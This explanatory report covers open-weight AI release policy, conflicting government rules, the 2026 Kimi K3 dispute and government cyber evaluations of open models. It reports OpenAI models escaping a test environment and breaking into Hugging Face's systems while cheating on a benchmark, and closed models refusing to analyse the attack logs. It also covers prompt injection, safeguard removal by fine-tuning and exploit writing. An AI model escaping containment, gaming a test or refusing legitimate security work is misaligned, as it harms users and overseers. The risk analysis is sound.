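# Open-source AI and the risk of a patchwork of rules: how release policy interacts with government regulation

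## What is an openly released AI model, and why is it hard to regulate?

An openly released AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. With most of the best-known chatbots, the company instead keeps the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Many of the rules that governments are now writing for AI assume this closed arrangement. Lawmakers ask a developer to monitor how people use its model, to repair or withdraw it when something goes wrong, and to obey the law of each place where it does business. A developer who has published a model has given up much of the power to do these things, and copies may be in many countries at once. Whether the rules of different governments can fit together for such a model depends on what the developer has released and to whom.

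### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

A language model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the text it trains on. The weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer, so anyone who has a copy of them and large enough computers can run the model. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive.

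Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, and with them the model's behaviour or skills. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests largely by adjusting its weights, and someone else can reverse those adjustments. Nobel and colleagues point to badLlama, a version of Meta's Llama model without any of the original safeguards, and put the cost of removing such safeguards at less than $200.

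Without the training data, a person who downloads a model's weights can change what the model does but cannot find out why it behaved as it did. They also cannot rebuild the model from scratch or move it to a different architecture (the structure that determines how the weights interact).

A licence sets out what other people may do with a model's files. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which developers borrowed from software, allow almost anything. Other licences carry conditions, and some come with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded as of January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. About 61% had a permissive licence, and only 21% had an acceptable use policy.

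The legal force of those policies is also doubtful. Software licences rest on copyright, and no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have also been sceptical of terms shown only through a link and never visibly accepted.

### Degrees of openness

In everyday use "open-source AI" means nearly any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term far more narrowly. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, everyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply what a person needs to exercise those freedoms:

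- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item does not require publishing the data itself. Some participants in the drafting wanted every training text published. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives two reasons for refusing in its answers to common questions: a hospital cannot lawfully share patient records, and a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The Initiative applies the same test to a whole system, a model or weights alone, so a developer who publishes only weights does not meet it. Models whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds, are usually called *open-weight*.

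Olmo 3.1, which the American non-profit Ai2 released in December 2025, is among the more open models. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists public training data, fine-tuning data, training code, documentation and two sets of weights, and an Apache 2.0 licence for the model itself. Outside researchers have used the extra material for work they could not have done with weights alone. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), they searched Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions and showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

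Kimi K3 is less open, though its licence is generous. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, with two main conditions. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The requirement to sign an agreement is enough to put K3 outside the Initiative's definition. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* called it open-source.

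Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has a similar threshold for hosts and also restricts use. Amazon (2026) advertised the open weights as a way for customers to run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the licence, Amazon forbids users to deliberately circumvent the model's safeguards. Variants that circumvent them were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after the release.

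In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue against ranking all models on a single scale from closed to open. They divide an AI system into eight components, including data, code, weights and computing power, each of which can be more or less open. The distinction matters to regulators because removing a safeguard requires the weights, while auditing a model also requires the data. A law that favours "open source" models therefore has to specify which components count, and the European Union's legal definition differs from the Open Source Initiative's on training data.

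### From developer to user

Within weeks, several companies were offering Kimi K3. Moonshot trained the model and at first offered it only through its own service. When Moonshot uploaded the weights to Hugging Face on 27 July, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers running K3 for customers. NVIDIA (2026) began offering it in August under its own terms of service, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. A company can also fine-tune the weights and distribute the result, and another can build that version into a product that members of the public talk to.

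| Actor | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Moonshot) | How it trained and tested the model; after release, little beyond download counts and public reports | The licence, the contents of the release, later versions |
| Host that stores the weights (Hugging Face) | Who uploads and downloads which files | Whether the files stay on its own site |
| Host that runs the model (NVIDIA and others) | Requests and answers, if it keeps records | Filters, customer accounts, which version it runs |
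| Downstream modifier | The weights and its own training examples | The altered model's behaviour, safeguards included |
| Deployer | Its customers and what they do with the product | The choice of model, and the instructions, filters and human checks around it |
| User | The answers, and sometimes the model's name | Their own requests |

Knowledge of a model and control over it are split among the parties that handle it. Moonshot knows the most about how K3 was made but the least about what people do with it. A deployer knows its own product but may know nothing about the training data. A host that runs the model is best placed to notice misuse, but it may have promised its customers not to look. KIberblick reports, for example, that Amazon's cloud service tells customers it does not store what they send to Ergo. One person with enough hardware can also download, alter, deploy and use a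 model alone, and then nobody else sees what is done with it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The ability to recall a model is the clearest thing lost when it is released openly. The operator of a closed model can switch it off. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, every copy on other people's machines would still work, and nobody would have to install a repaired version. Legislators often want the power to have a model withdrawn. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. An open developer can meet part of such a request by no longer offering the files, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

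Developers also can't monitor how people use downloaded copies of a model. A company that runs its own model can look for customers who seem to be planning an attack and close their accounts, but a person who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer no data. This can conflict with legal duties, as it would have under California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Nobel and colleagues read the bill as requiring developers to certify monitoring and take on obligations after release that no developer could meet for an open-weight frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). On that reading, the bill would have stopped open release of such models without explicitly banning it.

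The developer also cannot keep a published model inside one country. The provider of a closed service can refuse customers from a given country or give them a different version. Published weights are the same file everywhere, and anyone who downloads them can carry a copy across a border on a disk. Yet regulators normally expect a supplier to comply with local law wherever people use its product. Developers have responded by passing this duty on to the people who use their models. Moonshot AI requires licensees to comply with "applicable laws and regulations" without specifying which ones apply. Amazon declares, according to KIberblick, that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that European law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so anyone who builds such a tool bears the risk alone. These clauses may decide who pays for harm, but they don't keep the file out of any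 country.

These losses are real but easy to overstate, at least for the largest models. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's current data-centre processors, depending on the type. Most people will therefore use a model of that size through a commercial host, which a government can find. The newsletter Interconnected makes a more specific argument about K3. Officials in Washington were debating how to restrict Chinese models, and it is unclear whether American courts would let them prohibit a mere download. Moonshot now requires large hosts to sign a contract, however, and the government could block that transaction. Regulating hosts is less effective for small models that run on a laptop, and it does not affect anyone who runs a large model privately.

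Duties that apply before release fit open and closed models about equally well, because a developer who plans to publish a model can still test it, record the results and show them to an authority first. Duties that continue after release are harder to apply to open models.

### What counts as a patchwork

A patchwork here means a set of rules from several governments that apply to the same model and differ, overlap or conflict. People who complain of a patchwork often treat difference, overlap and conflict as one problem, though they impose quite different burdens.

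Some rules differ without conflicting. As Chae and colleagues describe them, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both make developers disclose safety risks, mainly for models above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Its developer has to know both rules but can obey both without difficulty.

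Rules duplicate each other when a developer must do much the same work for two authorities. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations exceeds both thresholds. If the two authorities require the same facts about the same risks in different formats, the second report costs money and adds little safety. If one document would satisfy both, little duplication remains.

Rules conflict when no single course of action satisfies all of them. Suppose one government requires every model to refuse questions about a certain political event, and another forbids developers to build in such refusals. A closed service can obey both by running two versions and checking where each customer is. An open developer has one file that will reach both countries, so it must either break a law or not publish. The developer would avoid this conflict if both governments applied their rules to deployers instead, because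 a deployer in either country could adapt the model to local law.

A duty that no open developer can perform, such as recalling every copy of a model, is a separate problem from the patchwork of rules. A single government can create this problem, and agreement among governments would not solve it, because open release would end if they all adopted the same impossible duty.

All these kinds of differences arise both among American states and among countries. States pass their own AI laws, but Congress has the power to override them (preemption). Countries have no common legislature outside blocs such as the European Union. A company in Texas that fine-tunes Kimi K3 and sells the result in California and Germany has to deal with both state and national differences, using a model whose developer answers to the Chinese government.

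## What do supporters and critics of open release disagree about?

In July 2026, Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over whether developers should be free to publish models this capable. The main companies' written positions are closer to one another than that month's headlines suggested. On 22 July, for example, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Within five days, OpenAI had signed a letter in favour of open models, and the head of Anthropic had written that he opposed banning them.

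### July 2026

Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July and claimed world-class performance on several benchmarks, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Moonshot promised to release the weights later that month.

American officials had worried about Chinese open models for some time. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the administration had considered measures against them the year before. One was to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.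 Officials who feared that the measures would harm innovation had blocked them, but K3 revived the plans.

That week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had probably come too late to be used to train K3.

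On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, including Amazon (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

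The signatories ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but they don't describe any restriction they would consider timely. They also defend ordinary distillation and ask for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. They don't mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out.

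Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, in which case open weights are irrelevant. His second is misuse of powerful models, which he argued a ban on their use by American businesses would not help prevent, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter control of chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

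The administration then backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. According to another summary in The Decoder, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

### The case for open release

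Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sorts the parties by what they fear. The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, fear that a few companies or governments will control AI. Amodei fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, as do the more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs who petitioned Washington that month for tools to slow development. Supporters of open release make several separate claims, some stronger than others.

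**Competition.** A startup can build on an open model without paying to train one, and model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers then compete for its business. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, said Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". The early evidence from K3 is mixed. Willison noted that most of the seven hosts that initially offered it charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

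Critics have a more serious reply, based on the signatories' own observation that most tasks suit efficient, specialised models and only a few need frontier capability. If so, the public could get much of the benefit of competition even if developers held back the few models that might be dangerous. Supporters can answer that a much weaker model would have put less pressure on American companies than K3 did, because K3 came close to the frontier.

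**Privacy and control.** An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there, can adapt the model as it likes and does not depend on one supplier. Amodei accepts this too. Running open models itself helped Hugging Face in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

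When people run open models privately on their own hardware, nobody else can see misuse. Closed services can monitor for it, but they may lose some of that advantage. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's manifesto of 10 August, proposes a private mode for AI agents in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Meta could still switch such a service off, but it would find misuse much harder to spot.

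**Outside scrutiny.** The signatories argue that many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have long done with open-source software. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and the comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Programmers can read software, fix a fault and release a new version, which users install to protect themselves. Weights are much harder to read, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version. Scrutiny of open models still produces knowledge that developers can use in their next model, whether or not they release it openly.

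**Stronger defence.** The signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. The Hugging Face episode supports this argument as it applies to cybersecurity. Zuckerberg adds that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more out of the same model.

Amodei offers biology as a counterexample. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm with them. He expects governments to control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and says that developers should adjust their strategy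 if harmful examples begin to appear. That adjustment would work poorly for open weights, because developers could withhold future models but not recall those already released.

**Independence from a few firms.** In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business structure, agreed with him that open-source AI is vital to prevent oligarchs from controlling everything. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. This helped their argument, because no government could have withdrawn downloaded copies of a model in the same way.

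Open weights shift only part of the power, though, because few companies can train a frontier model and each decides whether to publish its next one. Meta had paused its open releases, then announced in August that it would resume them with a model called Muse Glimmer.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of open release concede the main fact their critics rely on. The letter Microsoft published acknowledges that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

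The best reply is that restricting open release might not keep capabilities from attackers. The signatories point out that attackers can breach closed systems as well. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese company publishes. Strict American rules might therefore leave much the same capabilities available to download, only from Chinese developers. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but it has little force for a model that is well ahead of anything already published, because releasing that model would itself make the new capability available to everyone.

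Critics also worry that users can remove the safeguards from open models. Amodei says that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models, and badLlama, the version of Llama without safeguards, supports his claim. Nvidia answers that people try to weaken the safeguards of closed systems too, which is true, but the operator of a closed model can still respond to an attempt. Amodei does mention research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that may make open models safer. If such methods worked well enough, one of the main reasons to treat open models differently would disappear.

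Critics also worry about misuse by people whom nobody can identify. Supporters reply that society can stop such people at other points in an attack. Zuckerberg wants governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials. Similarly, the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require companies that sell custom-made genes to screen the sequences and verify certain customers. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. But Anthropic presents its measures as an addition to testing, and Zuckerberg also wants developers to keep reducing the biological risks in their models.

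The size of this danger is an empirical question. British and American government testers found K3's cyber skills significantly below those of other frontier models, which weakens the case for alarm about K3 in particular. The break-in at Hugging Face came from models whose weights OpenAI had not published. That is evidence against assuming that closed models are safe, but it gives no reason to think the same models would have been safer if their weights had been public.

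### Who gains from which rule

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" in model revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains how that could happen without a ban. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

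The evidence of lobbying all comes from anonymous sources. One source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. According to The Decoder's summary, The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

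Amodei admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says that this has never been his goal. The details of Anthropic's framework partly support him. Its duties would cover Anthropic but exempt most startups, because they would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Axios, Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

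The charge is stronger against Anthropic's other requests, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, whatever Amodei's motives are. The lobbying reports and his denial can both be true, since a company can seek limits on certain Chinese models without wanting to ban open weights altogether.

Forlini is equally sceptical of the other camp and thinks everyone who commented on the ban had a business interest in preventing it.

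| Party | Position in summer 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No ban; mandatory testing, chip controls, action against distillation | Sells access to closed models, plans a stock-market listing, and faces price pressure from open models |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter; wants a national framework | Much the same, but it also has an open model and wants less government interference in releases |
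| Google | Signed the letter; its AI chief proposes testing | Sells mostly closed models and can afford certification |
| Meta | Wide release, no fixed review period | Wants billions of users for its agents, and freer rules on training data and distillation |
| Nvidia | Led support for the letter | Sells more chips when more organisations run models, and some large customers are designing their own chips |
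| Replit and similar companies | Signed the letter | Build products on other companies' models and want them cheap and adaptable |
| Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed the letter | Back startups that gain from cheap models |
| Moonshot AI | Publishes weights under its own licence | Large hosts must negotiate with it before selling access to K3 |

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain, so commercial interest is a poor guide to who is right about questions such as how easily safeguards can be removed.

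### What remains in dispute

None of the main companies publicly asks for a blanket ban on open weights, and several want outside testing of the most capable models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country and would exempt all weaker models. Amodei says he is heartened by industry proposals of this kind.

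Supporters and critics agree less about testing than it seems, because what matters most is what happens when a model fails a test. Hassabis and Amodei both want rules that could eventually stop a release. The letter's signatories praise benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but they do not ask the government to require either. Zuckerberg would give the government unfinished versions of new models so it could repair critical systems early, but he opposes a rigid review timeline and warns that even a month's delay could put the American lead at risk.

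The underlying disagreement is about who has to prove what. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Amodei wants the developer to test first, and thinks the tests should also be used to determine whether open models pose extra risk. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the harm is limited and people can repair it. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, waiting would mean acting only after the pandemic had started, so Amodei has the better argument in that case. Delaying a release also holds back research and competition, but a developer can usually end the delay by publishing later. Zuckerberg would object that a country that loses its lead may not regain it.

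The parties also differ on the capability threshold. Hassabis would use scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Anthropic's combination of computing power and money is easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model from a small developer, and a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may come to require less computing power, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The letter's signatories don't specify a level.

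Hassabis and Amodei both say open models should face the same rules as closed ones. In practice, equal rules could still be harder on open models. One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency act when an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe even with the developer's active safeguards in place. An evaluator would probably have to discount any safeguard that users can remove, so an open model could fail where a closed model with the same abilities passed. Supporters of open release may consider that result discriminatory, while critics may consider it an accurate measure of risk. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, launched on 27 July, leans towards lighter rules and wants regulators to see open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

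Amodei also writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without that cooperation, an American testing rule could bind Meta and perhaps the American hosts that offer K3, but Moonshot would remain free to publish the next version of the model.

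## How much risk does open release add?

A published model with a dangerous skill doesn't add much danger if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, from a textbook, a closed chatbot or last year's open model. Researchers try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing tools. Few people on either side of the dispute over Kimi K3 would reject this measure, but the two sides get different answers, partly because they compare the release with different alternatives.

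### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing the risk that open release adds in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, including who would attack whom and how. The analyst then works out how much of that harm people can do without open models and how well existing defences stop it. The next step is to assess how much risk the release adds and how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst writes down the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

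The US Commerce Department came to much the same view in July 2024. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had to advise President Biden on open-weight models, compared their risks with those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government not to restrict open release for the time being, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the evidence changed. That was reasonable in 2024. Since then, researchers and government testers have learned a great deal about cyberattacks, and most of it is less reassuring than the evidence the NTIA had. Public evidence about biological weapons is still thin.

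An experiment with the web browser Firefox shows how the test works. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied a threat to Firefox's 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update containing it. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap.

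Before AI, skilled hackers could already exploit the patch gap, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. The most capable closed models can also write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), though their operators can refuse requests and close suspicious accounts. Users' main defence is to get the update quickly.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Ament and colleagues found that the model, working on its own with about $1,000 of computing, could turn Mozilla's published fixes into an attack that compromised six recent Firefox releases. An attacker could read files on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page. The release made a rare skill cheap, and nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it.

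Defenders can adapt by using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws themselves. Mozilla could also shorten the patch gap, which would protect users against human hackers and attackers using closed models too. The experiment doesn't show how many criminals will use the method, or how many of them had no good alternative before. Still, the release clearly added some risk, at least until software makers deliver fixes faster.

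How much risk the open release of GLM-5.3 added depends on the baseline. The model costs less than human experts and can work at scale. Its main difference from a closed model is the loss of supervision. It may add almost no risk if another open model of similar skill is already available. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives two reasons to estimate the added risk lower. Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the operator lets them fine-tune it, and restrictions may push users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and other channels that nobody oversees. Both arguments have some force, though a company that sells fine-tuning can still stop a customer who misuses it.

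### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models keep improving, so researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a length of time. They take an open model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka did this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

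The gap varies from one release to the next, so an average is more useful for policy. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the same group estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. All these estimates count only models that companies have released, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

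A general index may not show how strong or weak a model is in a dangerous field. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured separately how far open-weight models lag in hacking skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

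AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest were suited to a technically minded novice, and the hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

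On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release.

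AISI gives the simulated networks less weight, because it had only a few of them and could not tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or for lack of long-term planning. The networks also had no active defenders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In the study, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At $1.19 a run, a criminal with a weaker model can afford many more attempts, which may make up for part of the lag.

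### What government tests have found

In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated several DeepSeek models and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. This gives businesses good reason to be careful about using DeepSeek, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk, because a model's poor security doesn't deter attackers from using it.

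CAISI's later evaluations are more relevant to misuse. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026) and published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.2 helped with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. It resisted manipulation better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that this resistance offers limited protection once people run the model themselves.

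On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British and American institutes jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For comparison, Shen (2026) gives the top American models' average score in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

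| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws for which the model gained full power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on "The Last Ones" | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the two best |

K3 was well behind, but the gap in what an attacker could use was smaller than the gap in the table. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3's one complete attack also led UK AISI and CAISI to conclude that it could break into small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.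 They called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

Better open models followed within weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, a skill they had first seen in Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a little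 more cautious, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

In its July study, AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI answered that question on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. The danger can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same, because attackers get whatever frontier models could do several months earlier.

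### What developers try before release

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to make an open release safer, because users can remove the safeguards. Some developers also make little effort to do it. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. To assess the risk of publishing a model, a developer has to test what it can do without its safeguards.

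Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much risk their release would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the work. The researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to a web browser, and on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

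Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

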